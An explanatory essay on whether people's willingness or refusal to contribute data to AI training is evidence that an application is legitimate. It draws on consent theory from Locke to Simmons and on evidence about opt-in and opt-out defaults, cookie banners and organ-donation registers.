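# Willingness to Contribute as a Signal of Legitimacy for AI Training Uses

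## What the question is and the terms it needs

Developers train artificial intelligence (AI) systems on material that people produce, such as writing, voice recordings, photographs, medical records, conversations with chatbots, and ratings of a chatbot's answers. Some people contribute this material gladly, some refuse, and many never decide and leave the default setting in place. These patterns may be evidence of which uses of AI the public finds legitimate. How much evidence they provide is partly a statistical question and partly a philosophical one.

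Suppose a speaker of Votic, a nearly extinct language of north-western Russia, spends an evening reading sentences aloud for a project that builds speech recognition for small languages. A month later an advertising company asks her for the same recordings, and she says no, even though sending the files would take her only a minute. The obvious explanation is that she approves of the first use and disapproves of the second.

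She is invented, but her behaviour has real counterparts. Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand set up Te Hiku Media, a charitable broadcaster, to revive their language. ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, reports that Te Hiku gathered over 300 hours of speech in the first ten days of using its recording app. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*, a news report by New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ, adds that Te Hiku turned down several companies that wanted to commercialise its data.

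One proposal is to observe what people contribute to each AI application and what they withhold, and to infer from this which applications they find legitimate. A contribution here is data, labels, ratings or creative work that someone gives and a developer uses to train an AI system, such as the Votic speaker's evening of recordings. The proposal has some appeal because answering a survey takes almost no effort, whereas making recordings can take an evening and refusing can mean giving up a payment or a useful service. A more ambitious version would use the same patterns to help decide what an AI system should value.

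### What a refusal can be aimed at

The speaker might have objected to the application (what the trained system will do), the developer, or the way the developer obtained the data. Indigenous language communities have refused for each of these reasons.

Te Hiku's licence terms mostly restrict what its speech tools can be used for. Outside programmers must first sign an agreement that forbids surveillance, tracking and the mining of Māori data, among other things, whoever they work for (Kukutai, 2024, *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*). Other communities refuse particular developers. Running Wolf, who works on speech recognition for Native American languages, told RNZ that many communities will not work with a handful of large corporations. Such a refusal applies to a company without specifying what it might have built.

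People can object to how developers obtain data and still strongly want the application. *Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika*, an article about Te Hiku Media, points out that speakers of many Indigenous languages cannot use voice technology, because the large datasets it needs do not exist. It also says that these communities are wary of supplying the data because outsiders have often taken their knowledge without consent, compensation or recognition.

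In practice, a request for data combines an application, a developer and a method of collection. In the Votic example, the second request came from a different organisation and also served a different purpose. To find out which difference mattered, an observer would have to vary them one at a time. The speaker might give her recordings to the advertising company if it were compiling a Votic dictionary. She might refuse the language project if it planned to sell voice profiles, and she might refuse either organisation if it had copied her voice from a family website without asking. Her refusal is good evidence about advertising only if she would also refuse other developers who wanted the recordings for advertising.

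Philosophers make a similar division when they write about power. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) borrow three questions from Seth Lazar: who holds power, how they exercise it and what ends it serves. They use the word "legitimacy" only for the first. In their usage, a speaker who objects to the company is questioning its legitimacy, while one who objects to advertising is complaining about ends. The proposal is about applications, so it needs the looser, everyday sense of the word, as in "a legitimate use".

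### Two meanings of legitimacy

A use of power or data has normative legitimacy if it is in fact justified to the people it affects, and perceived legitimacy if people believe it is justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) calls perceived legitimacy "descriptive" and traces the idea to the sociologist Max Weber, who held that every system of authority rests on a belief among those who obey it. Normative legitimacy depends on a standard of justification, and philosophers disagree about what that standard is.

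The two often agree, since people's beliefs respond to how institutions behave, but they can also differ. Stone and Mittelstadt give the examples of Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron, which all had good reputations until their misconduct came out. They expect the gap to be wider for automated systems because people stop questioning what they use every day, computation seems objective, and owners keep the workings secret. Conversely, patients might distrust a hospital's careful and well-supervised project because of a scandal somewhere else.

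Perceived legitimacy still matters, because people's willingness to support and use a system depends on it. Stone and Mittelstadt acknowledge that campaigners can also use a lack of it to force changes. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, goes further and argues that the aim of AI law should be to secure public recognition. Abiri distinguishes recognition from alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the right objectives safely. A system could be well aligned even if the public does not accept that anyone had the right to set its objectives. Abiri's precedent is social media, which widened access to speech while people increasingly asked why a few firms should make the rules.

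Abiri credits the belief-based definition to the political theorist David Beetham, but the passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes from Beetham supports an intermediate position, in which power over people is legitimate when "it can be justified in terms of their beliefs". On that view, an observer needs to know people's standards as well as their verdicts. A record of who contributed to what contains at most their verdicts. It is primarily evidence about perceived legitimacy, although some theories of consent hold that voluntary agreement can itself help to justify a use.

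### How contributed material enters an AI system

A current AI model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training as running examples through the model and adjusting the weights whenever it makes a mistake. A contribution therefore shifts the weights slightly, as do millions of other examples. The model does not normally hold a separate file for each contributor, though language models sometimes memorise passages and reproduce them.

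Human material reaches the weights by several routes.

- Pretraining text comes first and is by far the largest in volume. The model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection. Developers copy much of the collection from public websites and license some of it from publishers. Many of the people who wrote it never gave it to anyone for this purpose, so it is training data without being a contribution in the sense defined above.
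- Chat logs are what users type to a chatbot and what it answers. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, compared the privacy policies of six American developers and describe how chats can pass into training, in some cases together with uploaded files, images or voice recordings.
- Human ratings usually come after pretraining. A rater sees two answers to the same question and marks the better one, and the developer then adjusts the model towards answers that raters would prefer. Of all the routes, this one carries people's judgments about good behaviour most directly.
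- Specialised records include scans with a doctor's diagnosis attached and voice clips with a transcript. A developer may use them to build a system with a single job, or to improve a general one.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), a form that companies must fill in when they put a general-purpose model on the European market, covers all these routes. It also covers synthetic data, meaning text or images that another AI model generated. This matters to contributors because a model that learns from a person's writing can produce text that trains a second model, even though the writer has had no dealings with the second developer. The compulsory part of the form excludes documents that a system only looks up while answering a question, unless the model learns from them.

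A general-purpose model can perform many kinds of task, whereas older systems had a single function. The same weights can help one customer summarise case law and another write advertising copy. Other companies can then modify the model for purposes that its first developer did not plan. A user's conversation about a skin rash may contribute, to a tiny and unmeasurable degree, to all of these uses. King and colleagues see a conflict here with purpose limitation, the data-protection principle that an organisation should use data only for the purpose for which it collected them. This also creates a difficulty for the proposal, because a person who lets a general-purpose developer use her data cannot agree to medical uses and refuse advertising, so her agreement does not show whether she considers either use legitimate.

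Open datasets raise the same problem in a simpler form. Volunteers for Mozilla's Common Voice project read sentences aloud and check one another's clips, and anyone who wants to build a voice application can use the results. Mozilla's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 24.0* (2025) includes a Votic collection of 427 clips. Its description lists speech recognition, language learning and heritage revitalisation as intended uses. It forbids re-sharing the dataset or trying to identify the speakers, but does not exclude any industry. If the Votic speaker had spent her evening recording for Common Voice, the advertising company could have downloaded her clips and trained a speech recogniser on them without asking her. She would in effect have agreed to both uses, perhaps without ever knowing it, which Te Hiku's signed agreements are meant to prevent.

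### Words for the choices people face

Under opt-in, a developer uses a person's data only after the person agrees, while under opt-out it uses the data until the person refuses. The default is what happens to the data if the person does nothing. King and colleagues report that until September 2025, the policy of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, allowed training on a user's conversations only if the user had explicitly agreed, and that the company then moved to opt-out. If a user ignored the setting, their conversations stayed out of training before the change but could be included after it, even though the user had expressed no opinion in either period. Most people leave defaults alone, so there are many such users.

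Friction is the time, knowledge and effort a person needs to act on a choice. A switch three menus down has more friction than one on the first screen, and so does a choice that requires research. King and colleagues went through six OpenAI documents to work out how the company treats chats, and a user who wanted to make a fully informed choice would have to read them too.

Value specification means deciding which goals, rules and preferences an AI system should be trained to follow. One such decision is whether a medical chatbot should volunteer a grim prognosis or wait for the patient to ask. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, calls this the normative part of alignment and distinguishes it from the technical part, which is getting the system to follow whatever people have chosen. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) makes the same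 distinction and cites Sutrop's warning that developers may assume a capable enough system will also resolve the normative part.

### From a choice to a value in four steps

An argument needs four steps to get from the Votic speaker's two decisions to a conclusion about how anyone should build an AI system.

1. Behaviour. The observer establishes what the person actually did. This fails if the record shows a choice that somebody else made, as when a platform sets a refusal for all its users at once.
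2. Individual attitude. The observer infers from the behaviour what the person thinks of the application. This fails if she was refusing the company, needed the payment, or never noticed the setting.
3. Public attitude. The observer generalises from the people who faced the choice to the public. People who give up an evening for Votic probably care about Votic more than their neighbours do. Statisticians call the resulting error selection bias.
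4. Justified value. The observer moves from what the public accepts to what a system should be trained to follow. This fails if the public is mistaken, or if what it accepts has no bearing on the design decision in hand.

Each step can fail even if the others hold. Someone could log every click perfectly and still misread people's motives, or read one person's motives correctly and still know little about a country's. Modest doubts about each step also compound. Someone who gives each of the four steps an 80% chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones did, should give the whole argument only about a 41% chance.

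The third step involves a choice of population as well as a measurement, because "the public" might mean a system's users, the citizens of one country, or the people whom its decisions affect. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) criticizes alignment research for often leaving the population undefined and often giving no theoretical reason for its design choices. The choice matters for a tool that screens job applicants, for example, because the employees whose records trained it may have agreed willingly, while the applicants it rejects were never asked.

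Better records, cleverer experiments and larger samples can all strengthen the first three steps. Gabriel argues that such evidence cannot settle the fourth step on its own, because people can be mistaken in what they do and believe, and the fact that they choose something does not mean an AI system ought to promote it. A majority could be comfortable with a system that treats a minority badly.

Even when the public is right to accept an application, its acceptance does not specify the values the application should follow. Suppose every living Votic speaker supported the speech project for good reasons. Its developers would know that they may build the tool, but they would still have to decide whether it should accept a village pronunciation or correct it towards a standard. They could not infer the answer from the speakers' willingness to record sentences.

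## Whether taking part makes a use legitimate or only shows acceptance

Political philosophers have argued for more than three centuries about whether people consent to a government by living under it. Most citizens have never formally agreed to their government, but they use its roads and mostly obey its laws. Some philosophers treat this as consent, which would give the government a right to rule. Others treat it as evidence of approval at most, and sometimes not even that. Similarly, when a person's voice or writing trains an AI system, her participation might give the developer a permission it would otherwise lack, only show that she accepts the use, or do neither.

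### Locke, Hume and the man on the ship

John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) starts from the premise that people are naturally free, so only a person's own consent can subject him to political power. Since few people make an explicit promise to a state, Locke also allows for tacit consent. In his view, anyone who has "possessions, or enjoyment" of any part of a government's territory consents to its laws, whether by owning land, lodging for a week or travelling on the highway.

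Locke limits what tacit consent commits a person to. A landowner who has consented only tacitly has to obey while he enjoys the land, but he may sell it and join another state. A foreigner can live quietly in a country all his life without becoming a member of it, because membership requires an express promise. Even on this generous view of consent, using a chatbot would commit someone to the developer's rules only for as long as she used it. Training does not fit this view well, because the developer keeps what the system learned from her after she closes her account.

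Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), agrees that consent is the "best and most sacred" foundation of government but thinks governments have almost never had it. He argues that a person can consent tacitly only if he believes the matter depends on his choice, whereas most people think they owe allegiance by birth. Many also have no practical way to leave, such as a poor artisan who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages. Hume writes that we might as well claim a man accepts the authority of a ship's master by staying on board, even though others carried him there asleep and he would drown if he jumped.

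Hume gives a less famous example in the same essay that is more useful for interpreting data about behaviour. He imagines a usurper whose disciplined garrisons prevent even a murmur against him for ten or twelve years. The old king then returns and the people celebrate. They lived in the country under both rulers, so an observer who knew only where they lived would have to conclude that they consented equally to both. Behaviour is evidence of approval only if people who disapproved would have been less likely to behave that way.

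Davis (2017) defends Locke in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent* by reading tacit consent as a reasonable presumption that someone has actually consented, which further facts can rebut. On this reading the sleeping passenger is not a counterexample, because the facts about how he came aboard rebut the presumption. In AI training, whether it is reasonable to presume agreement from silence would depend on how often silent people do in fact agree, and anyone applying Davis's defence would need evidence of that for each setting.

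### What a binding yes requires

The most careful modern treatment is by Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*. He defines consent as an act by which someone intentionally gives another person a special right to do something that she would normally be free to control, and takes on an obligation not to interfere. She must do this knowingly and voluntarily. Silence can sometimes be enough. In Simmons's example, a chairman announces that the next board meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks for objections, and nobody speaks. The members have consented, provided that five conditions hold:

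- They know that the situation calls for their consent, which means that they are awake and heard the announcement.
- They have a reasonable period in which to object, and know how to do so.
- They know when that period ends.
- Objecting is reasonably easy. It would not be if the chairman accepted objections only from members who performed a back handspring.
- Objecting does not cost them dearly. Dismissal would be too high a price, but losing a lift to the station would not.

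These conditions do not rule out opt-out systems. If a developer showed every user a clear question about training, with a deadline and an equally easy way to refuse, silence might satisfy all five. The silence of a user who never opened the email about a policy change fails even the first. If a board member daydreams through a clear announcement, that is arguably her own fault, and perhaps the chairman may fairly proceed, but he still does not know what she thinks about Tuesday. A developer that gave proper notice could defend itself in the same way, but it would not know what a user who missed the notice thinks about training.

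Simmons separates acts that express consent from acts that only "imply" it. An act of the second kind might show that a person would have agreed if asked, or it might make no sense unless she was prepared to agree. It might also create the same obligation as consent but on other grounds, as joining a baseball game may oblige a player to accept the umpire's decisions. Suppose a man regularly uses a free translation tool that volunteers built from their own recordings. He has not agreed to contribute anything, though he may owe the project a recording in fairness because he has benefited from it.

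Simmons also distinguishes consent as an act from consent as an attitude of approval, and holds that the attitude has no bearing on anyone's rights. Either can occur without the other. An actor who needs the money might license her voice to a company she despises, and the Votic speaker might have been delighted to help with a dictionary whose editors never asked her. This is a difficulty for the proposal to infer legitimacy from contributions, because the inference requires evidence about attitudes and consent records document acts.

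Simmons doubts that a state could solve the problem by formally asking every adult to choose between staying and emigrating. People cannot take their home, family and friends with them, so leaving may be a small disaster even if someone else pays for the passage. Kane (2026), in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, makes a similar point about smartphones: people can protect their data by giving up the phone, but then they lose touch with their communities. The comparison with Hume's ship is fair for someone who would have to leave the internet to refuse, but much weaker for someone who could change one setting and carry on as before.

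### Beetham and Levi on what participation does

In *The Legitimation of Power*, David Beetham (1991) gives participation a larger role. He adds two conditions to the one about people's beliefs. Power has to follow established rules, and the people subject to it have to express consent through public actions, such as swearing allegiance, making an agreement or voting. These actions commit the people who take part and allow the powerful to show outsiders that they have support.

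This seems to favour the proposal, since taking part can help to make power legitimate. However, Beetham says these actions matter because they "confer legitimacy", which they can do even if people act from self-interest, and he explicitly denies that they matter as evidence of what people believe. On this account, a million sign-ups could add to a developer's legitimacy without revealing what the users think of its products. Beetham is also describing how power becomes legitimate within a particular society, by that society's conventions, and he leaves it to philosophers to say whether the power is morally justified. Probably no society yet has a settled convention under which leaving a privacy setting alone expresses consent to AI training.

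Beetham's distinction between contractual and expressive consent is more helpful. A contract commits the person who signs it, whatever her motive. Expressive consent is voluntary support, such as joining a revolutionary movement at the risk of one's life, and it loses its force if people join to advance their careers. Someone paid to rate chatbot answers is closer to the contractual case. A volunteer who reads sentences for Common Voice is closer to the expressive one, and only her participation is much evidence of attitudes. Beetham adds that power shapes the choices through which people consent. Workers can often choose an employer, but most cannot do without one. Similarly, if every good chatbot trained on its users' conversations, choosing one would show little about whether a user accepted the practice.

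Margaret Levi, a political scientist, does treat behaviour as evidence. Her *Consent, Dissent, and Patriotism* (1997) compares military service in Australia, Britain, Canada, France, New Zealand and the United States in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. She proposes that much compliance is "contingent consent", meaning that citizens volunteer or comply, even at some sacrifice to themselves, if they consider the government trustworthy and believe that other citizens are doing their share. She tests this against three other explanations: habit, ideological conviction, and calculation of rewards and penalties. If people serve from habit, a broken promise by the government should make little difference. If they calculate, their compliance should rise and fall with pay and punishment. If their consent is contingent, compliance should fall in the groups that the government has treated badly,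 even when the rewards and penalties are the same for everyone.

Canada is one of Levi's main cases. French-speaking Canadians volunteered for the First World War at lower rates than English-speaking Canadians, and many resisted when the government introduced conscription in 1917. Levi connects this to a history of broken commitments to French speakers. In 1942 the government asked voters to release it from a promise not to conscript men for service overseas. Quebec voted heavily against, while the country as a whole voted in favour. Distrust is a plausible explanation, but French speakers were also less attached to Britain, which would have produced much the same pattern.

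The logic of Levi's comparison applies fairly well to data. A researcher could compare two groups of users who face the same settings and the same effort, where the developer has broken a promise to only one of them, to see whether that group contributes less. The situations differ, though, because men of military age knew that their government wanted them and had strong reasons to think about their answer, whereas many people whose data trains AI systems do not know that anyone is asking. Levi's evidence also concerns trust in a government. A French-speaking Canadian could have thought the war just and still refused to fight for Ottawa, much as some Indigenous communities want speech technology but will not work with large corporations. Her method is therefore better suited to measuring whether people trust a developer than whether they accept an application. Volunteering is also better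 evidence of trust than compliance with conscription, because the penalties for refusing can make people comply without trust.

### Social licence

Social licence is informal public acceptance of a practice, beyond legal permission. The argument for caring about it is that an organisation can obey the law and still face public rejection, as happened with care.data, an English scheme for collecting patients' records from family doctors.

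Ajmani, Stapleton and colleagues (2024) describe another case in *Data Agency Theory*. Crisis Text Line, an American text-message suicide hotline, used conversations with people in crisis to train a customer service chatbot for a for-profit spin-off. After Politico reported this in 2022, critics accused the hotline of betraying its purpose and breaking its own terms. The hotline replied that users had agreed to terms of service that allowed business uses of their data. Even if it was right about the terms, that agreement was a poor guide to what people would accept.

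Writers disagree about what a social licence is. Pierce, Gallifant and colleagues (2024), in *Defining the Social Licence of Large Language Models in Healthcare*, say that people generally understand it as the use of data for socially beneficial purposes without individual consent. They trace the idea to debates in the late 1970s, when researchers worried that new consent rules would obstruct valuable studies or bias their samples. Bioethicists accepted some uses without consent, such as tracking an epidemic, but only with a strong ethical justification. Verhulst, in *A New Social Contract for AI?*, describes a social licence as a continuing process in which a community sets, signals and enforces the conditions for reusing data about it.

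Public attitudes to a data use can be measured, but calling them a licence suggests that they give permission, which needs a separate argument. An ordinary licence has an issuer, a holder and written conditions. The public has no office that issues licences for data use, and nobody has established how much approval would amount to one. Suppose 70% of adults support a hospital's AI project, but most of the patients whose records it needs object. A survey can measure both attitudes, but it can't establish whether the hospital has a licence. Verhulst's version is closer to an ordinary licence because somebody sets conditions, although this raises the question of who speaks for the community.

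The definition that Pierce and colleagues report creates another problem for the proposal. If a social licence covers uses for which nobody asked individuals to consent, individuals make no decisions to contribute that an observer could count. Evidence would have to come from surveys, protests and any refusals the system allows.

### People who never agreed and outputs that nobody foresaw

A person can waive only her own claims. Locke thought people could form a state without everyone else's consent because doing so "injures not the freedom of the rest", and he denied that a father's agreement could bind his children. Suppose a woman discusses her brother's depression with a chatbot and allows the developer to train on the conversation. She has agreed to the use of her own words, but that use mostly affects her brother's privacy.

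AI training can also affect people who appear nowhere in the data. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, retell a well-known story about the American retailer Target, which used an algorithm to identify pregnant customers from purchases such as vitamins and unscented products. A father complained that the company was sending his teenage daughter advertisements for baby products, and later learned that she was pregnant. The company could make this guess because it knew what other pregnant women had bought. Even if those women had agreed enthusiastically to the analysis of their purchases, they had no right to agree on the daughter's behalf.

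A rule requiring consent from everyone affected would seem to forbid almost everything people do, since nearly all of it affects someone else. Locke's wording suggests a narrower test, which is whether a use leaves other people as free as they were before. A Votic dictionary leaves the speakers' neighbours as free as they were. A system that rejects job applicants or exposes a pregnancy may take away something people have a claim to, and the contributors cannot authorise that even if they are unanimous. A majority vote could not authorise it either because, as Simmons points out, a theory on which only personal consent binds a person cannot also let the majority bind a dissenter. Groups may have other ways to make such decisions, but those need a justification other than individual consent.

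Pistilli and Trevelin add that even the contributor's own agreement covers less than it seems to. They describe three problems:

- The scope problem is that a contributor cannot foresee everything a system might produce from her data. A voice actor who agrees to audiobook narration may find that the same model can imitate her endorsing a politician or giving financial advice.
- The temporality problem is that she cannot fully withdraw. Her data has already influenced the model, and retraining it is slow and expensive. Some developers could divide the training data into separate portions so that they need to retrain only part of the system, but this is hard at scale and does not recall material that the model has already generated.
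- The autonomy trap is that agreeing now may reduce her choices later, for instance if her financial records help to build a system that then refuses her credit.

The scope problem is less damaging if consent does not require complete foresight. Most people think that surgical patients can consent to an operation even though they cannot predict exactly how it will go. They need to know only the kind of procedure and its main risks. By the same standard, an actor can validly agree to the use of her voice for audiobook narration if the developer is able and obliged to prevent other uses, but she cannot give informed agreement to "any purpose". Pistilli and Trevelin themselves mention a compatible proposal, which treats consent as a waiver of particular expectations. On that view, the actor waives only her expectation that nobody will synthesise her voice for audiobooks.

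The problem that people can change their minds is harder to answer. Locke's landowner could end his obligation to the government by selling his land, but someone who changes her mind about training may have no similar way to withdraw. Observers therefore should not assume that she still accepts the training just because her data remains in a model.

### Consent procedures as a matter of justice

Ajmani and colleagues think the focus on individual agreements is a mistake. They define data agency as a person's capacity to shape what happens with the data they create. Their first premise is that consent procedures determine this capacity for whole groups at once. For example, a social media company writes one set of terms for millions of people, and each user can only accept or reject it as a whole. Their second premise comes from the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who thought justice meant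 removing the oppression that institutions impose on social groups, not only distributing goods fairly. So if standard procedures systematically deprive data contributors of agency, changing those procedures is a matter of justice.

Data contributors may not be a social group in Young's sense. Almost everyone with an internet connection contributes data, including technology executives, and they do not share a social position as members of a racial minority often do. The first premise is convincing even if they are not such a group, and it matters more for interpreting behaviour. When a company writes the terms and people can only accept them all or leave, a high acceptance rate partly reflects the options the company chose to offer. A platform could raise its acceptance rate without changing anyone's opinion of training by removing the button that let people keep the service and refuse training.

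Data agency theory does not predict what users would choose under better terms, and some might agree just as readily. It implies that the procedure needs to be assessed before the acceptance rate can count for much as evidence or as permission.

### Which readings survive

Defenders of the proposal have a good reply to much of this. Contributing or refusing can require far more sacrifice than answering a poll. Levi's volunteers and Beetham's expressive consent are interesting because they involve such sacrifices. Someone who makes a sacrifice is less likely to be indifferent or merely polite to an interviewer.

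A sacrifice is not enough by itself, because the person may have made it for something else. The Votic speaker may contribute out of love for the language, or as a favour to the friend who runs the project, and have no view about speech recognition. Agreeing can indicate commitment when it requires a sacrifice, but when refusing would require one, agreeing may indicate only that the person was in no position to refuse.

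Taking part is reasonable evidence that people accept a specific use when they know about it, can refuse without losing much, and receive little for agreeing. Refusal is also informative if agreeing would have been easy, although people may be objecting to the developer rather than the use.

Participation can give permission in a somewhat different set of cases. The person has to agree intentionally, without coercion, to a reasonably definite use of something that is hers to give. She may agree for money and without enthusiasm. Her permission only partly justifies the use, because she cannot waive other people's claims or make a wrongful purpose acceptable by agreeing to it. Simmons's example is a promise to help with a murder, which is a real promise but creates no obligation.

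Being included in some of the largest datasets neither makes a use legitimate nor shows acceptance of it. A user who leaves a setting on without knowing it exists has not given permission or shown that she approves of the use. The same is true of a writer whose old blog a developer copied without telling her. Adding data from a million more people in the same position would not change this.

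## How much a yes, a no or silence can reveal

Whether someone contributes to an AI system depends on several things besides her opinion of it. A simple model treats them as amounts to add together. She contributes if:

**expected benefit + payment + approval of the use > privacy cost + friction**

Expected benefit is what she hopes to gain from the system herself, such as a speech recogniser that works with her accent. Approval is how much she wants the system to exist for reasons other than her own benefit, and it is negative if she objects to the system. Privacy cost includes both her dislike of being known and any harm she expects from the recipient's use of the data, so it can change with the application even when the data stay the same.

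As written, the model describes opt-in, where saying yes takes effort. Under opt-out, refusing takes effort, so she stays in unless her reasons against contributing outweigh her reasons in favour by more than that effort. Suppose her reasons in favour add up to 3, her loss of privacy counts as 2 against, and the effort of changing the setting counts as 4. She is mildly willing to contribute, but her data will stay out under opt-in and go in under opt-out. The same will happen to the data of a neighbour who is mildly unwilling.

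Approval is only one of the five terms, so people can refuse to contribute to a use they approve of, or contribute to one they disapprove of. A hospital might, for example, ask patients to send in photographs of their skin to train a tool that detects cancer.

| | Contributes | Refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Approves of the tool | Her father died of melanoma and she wants earlier diagnosis | He hopes the tool succeeds but is embarrassed to photograph his back |
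| Disapproves of the tool | She thinks only doctors should diagnose cancer, but she needs the £50 fee | He thinks only doctors should diagnose cancer, and £50 does not change his mind |

An observer sees whether a patient contributed and has to guess whether the patient approves. The accuracy of that guess depends on how often patients who approve and patients who disapprove contribute. Suppose half the patients approve, and 30% of those who approve send photographs, compared with 10% of those who disapprove. Then 75% of the contributors approve, so a yes is fairly good evidence of approval. But 44% of the refusers also approve, which is close to the 50% in the whole group, so a no reveals little.

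Now suppose the hospital already has the photographs and only asks patients to tick yes or no. If 95% of the patients who approve tick yes, and 60% of those who disapprove also do, then only 61% of the yeses come from patients who approve, while 89% of the noes come from patients who disapprove. In general, the easier a request is to agree to, the less a yes reveals about approval and the more a no reveals.

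### What an opt-out rate leaves open

Under opt-out, the only figure available is often the share of people who refused. That share is the product of three others:

**opt-out rate = share who object × share of objectors who know of the choice × share of those who complete it**

Suppose 60% of users in one country object to a company training on their data. Half of the objectors know they can refuse, and a quarter of those change the setting, so the opt-out rate is 60% × 50% × 25% = 7.5%. In another country only 10% object, but all of them know about the setting and three quarters change it, so the rate is 10% × 100% × 75% = 7.5%. The company could truthfully report the same opt-out rate in both countries, even though a majority objects only in the first.

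An observer who knew the awareness and completion rates could divide the opt-out rate by them to find the level of objection, but rough estimates do not help much. If awareness is between 50% and 100%, and completion between 25% and 75%, an opt-out rate of 7.5% fits any level of objection from 10% to 60%. The formula also leaves out refusals that platforms set for their users. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) attributes about three quarters of the website opt-outs on its Czech and Slovak lists to such refusals.

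Organ donation registers suggest how much procedure can affect recorded choices. England and the Netherlands both moved to opt-out in 2020. *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* (Jansen, Wind and colleagues, 2026) reports that 4% of people in England have registered a refusal, against 31% in the Netherlands. The Dutch government asked every adult for a decision and recorded those who did not answer as having "no objection". In England nobody has to register, and people can record a refusal only through a website or the health service's app, whereas about 89% of registrations in favour come through driving licence applications.

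Some of the gap is probably a real difference of opinion. In 2019, before either law changed, Dutch families declined donation in 58% of cases and English families in 32%, although the two countries count these cases somewhat differently. But the family refusal rates differ less than twofold, while registered refusals differ almost eightfold. So many English people who would have said no to a direct question have probably never registered a refusal.

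Silence can also come from people who think they have refused. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) had 563 American internet users install a browser extension that showed cookie banners, which ask permission to track visitors, in randomly varied designs. Most American websites treat closing the banner as acceptance, but 52.2% of participants believed it meant rejection. Participants explicitly rejected all cookies 16% of the time on average, but the researchers estimated that about 30% intended to reject, after interpreting each closed banner according to what the person believed closing it meant.

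The same experiment measured how much an extra step changes people's choices. On websites that the researchers assigned, 24% of choices were rejections when the banner displayed every option, but only about 6% were when the reject button was moved into a settings menu. Hiding the accept button had an even larger effect. In ordinary browsing, it cut acceptance from 61% to about 18%, and most of the people who would have accepted closed the banner instead. Because the researchers assigned banners at random, opinions about tracking cannot explain these differences. Colours and the order of the buttons made little difference.

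### How strongly people follow defaults

The best-known evidence on defaults is Johnson and Goldstein's 2003 article on organ donation. According to *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019), the percentage of people counted as registered donors was in the high nineties in opt-out countries and far lower in opt-in ones. Johnson and Goldstein suggested that changing the default could save many lives.

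The contrast holds between otherwise similar countries. In *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025) give registration rates of 99.5% for Austria, which has opt-out, and 36% for Germany, which has opt-in. Austrians are unlikely to be almost three times as willing to donate their organs as Germans.

Organ registers are an extreme case. Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people and a wide range of decisions. When the choice was yes or no, making yes the default raised the share of yeses by an average of 27 percentage points. The effect varied a great deal across the datasets: 46 showed a significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed no significant effect, and two showed the opposite effect.

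Jachimowicz and colleagues describe three reasons a default can influence people. People may take it as advice, treat it as something they already have and dislike giving up, or accept it because that is easier. If users leave a setting alone because changing it is a nuisance, their silence shows almost nothing about their opinions. If they take the default as advice, their silence shows some trust in whoever set it, although trusting a company's judgment is different from approving of a particular use. Jachimowicz and colleagues found larger effects where the default worked as advice or as the status quo, so silence may sometimes carry a little information.

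Defaults also change the price people put on their data. Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2023), in *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*, asked 5,028 Facebook users how much they would need to be paid to share their posts, likes, friend lists and other information, with real payments at stake. Participants asked for 14–22% less when sharing was the default than when they had to opt in. Offering prices from $0 to $50, instead of from $50 to $100, lowered the amounts by 37–53%. The data were the same in every condition, so participants had no fixed price for them.

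### Whether a registered yes leads to a donation

If a higher registration rate meant greater willingness, countries that switched to opt-out should have seen many more donations. Güntürkün and colleagues compared six countries that switched between 2000 and 2023 with 18 that kept opt-in. They estimated that switching added 1.21 deceased donors per million people per year, an increase of about 7%, but the uncertainty range includes no effect. Results ranged from about five extra donors per million in Wales and Argentina to three fewer in England. Because the study covers only six switches, three of them during the Covid-19 pandemic (England, Scotland and the Netherlands), it does not rule out a useful effect, but it makes an effect as large as the registration gap very unlikely. *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), a review of field evidence, also treats presumed consent as one factor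 among many and stresses investment in hospitals' ability to recover and transplant organs.

According to Jansen and colleagues, 58% of the Dutch population now has a registration that permits donation, yet the share of all potential donors for whom doctors obtained consent stayed at around 35% from 2017 to 2025. Doctors still talk to the family. Families usually agreed when the patient had registered a yes, but declined in more than half of the cases where the patient was listed as "no objection" after not answering a letter. Families have their own reasons for declining, so this does not show what the patients wanted, but they evidently did not treat an unanswered letter as a yes. AI training has no comparable check, because a developer can use a silent user's data without talking to anyone who knows her.

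Güntürkün and colleagues also found that donations by living people fell by 4.59 per million, or 29%, after countries switched to opt-out. Their surveys and experiments suggest that opt-out makes people think there are already enough organs. In one comparison, Austrians were less willing than Germans to give an organ while alive to a friend, a distant relative or a stranger, but about as willing to give one to close family. Contributions can therefore fall without any fall in approval, because people think others have met the need. Volunteers might stop recording sentences for a speech project for the same reason.

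### Using two defaults to separate preferences from inertia

An observer can learn much more by seeing how similar people choose under both defaults. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, work out exactly how much. Suppose a developer randomly divides its users into two groups. In the opt-in group, 20% agree to training. In the opt-out group, 10% refuse. Each user faces only one of the defaults, so the developer cannot tell whether a particular person is following it, but it can calculate how many people of each type there are:

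| Type of person | Under opt-in | Under opt-out | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says yes | In | In | 20% |
| Always says no | Out | Out | 10% |
| Follows the default | Out | In | 70% |
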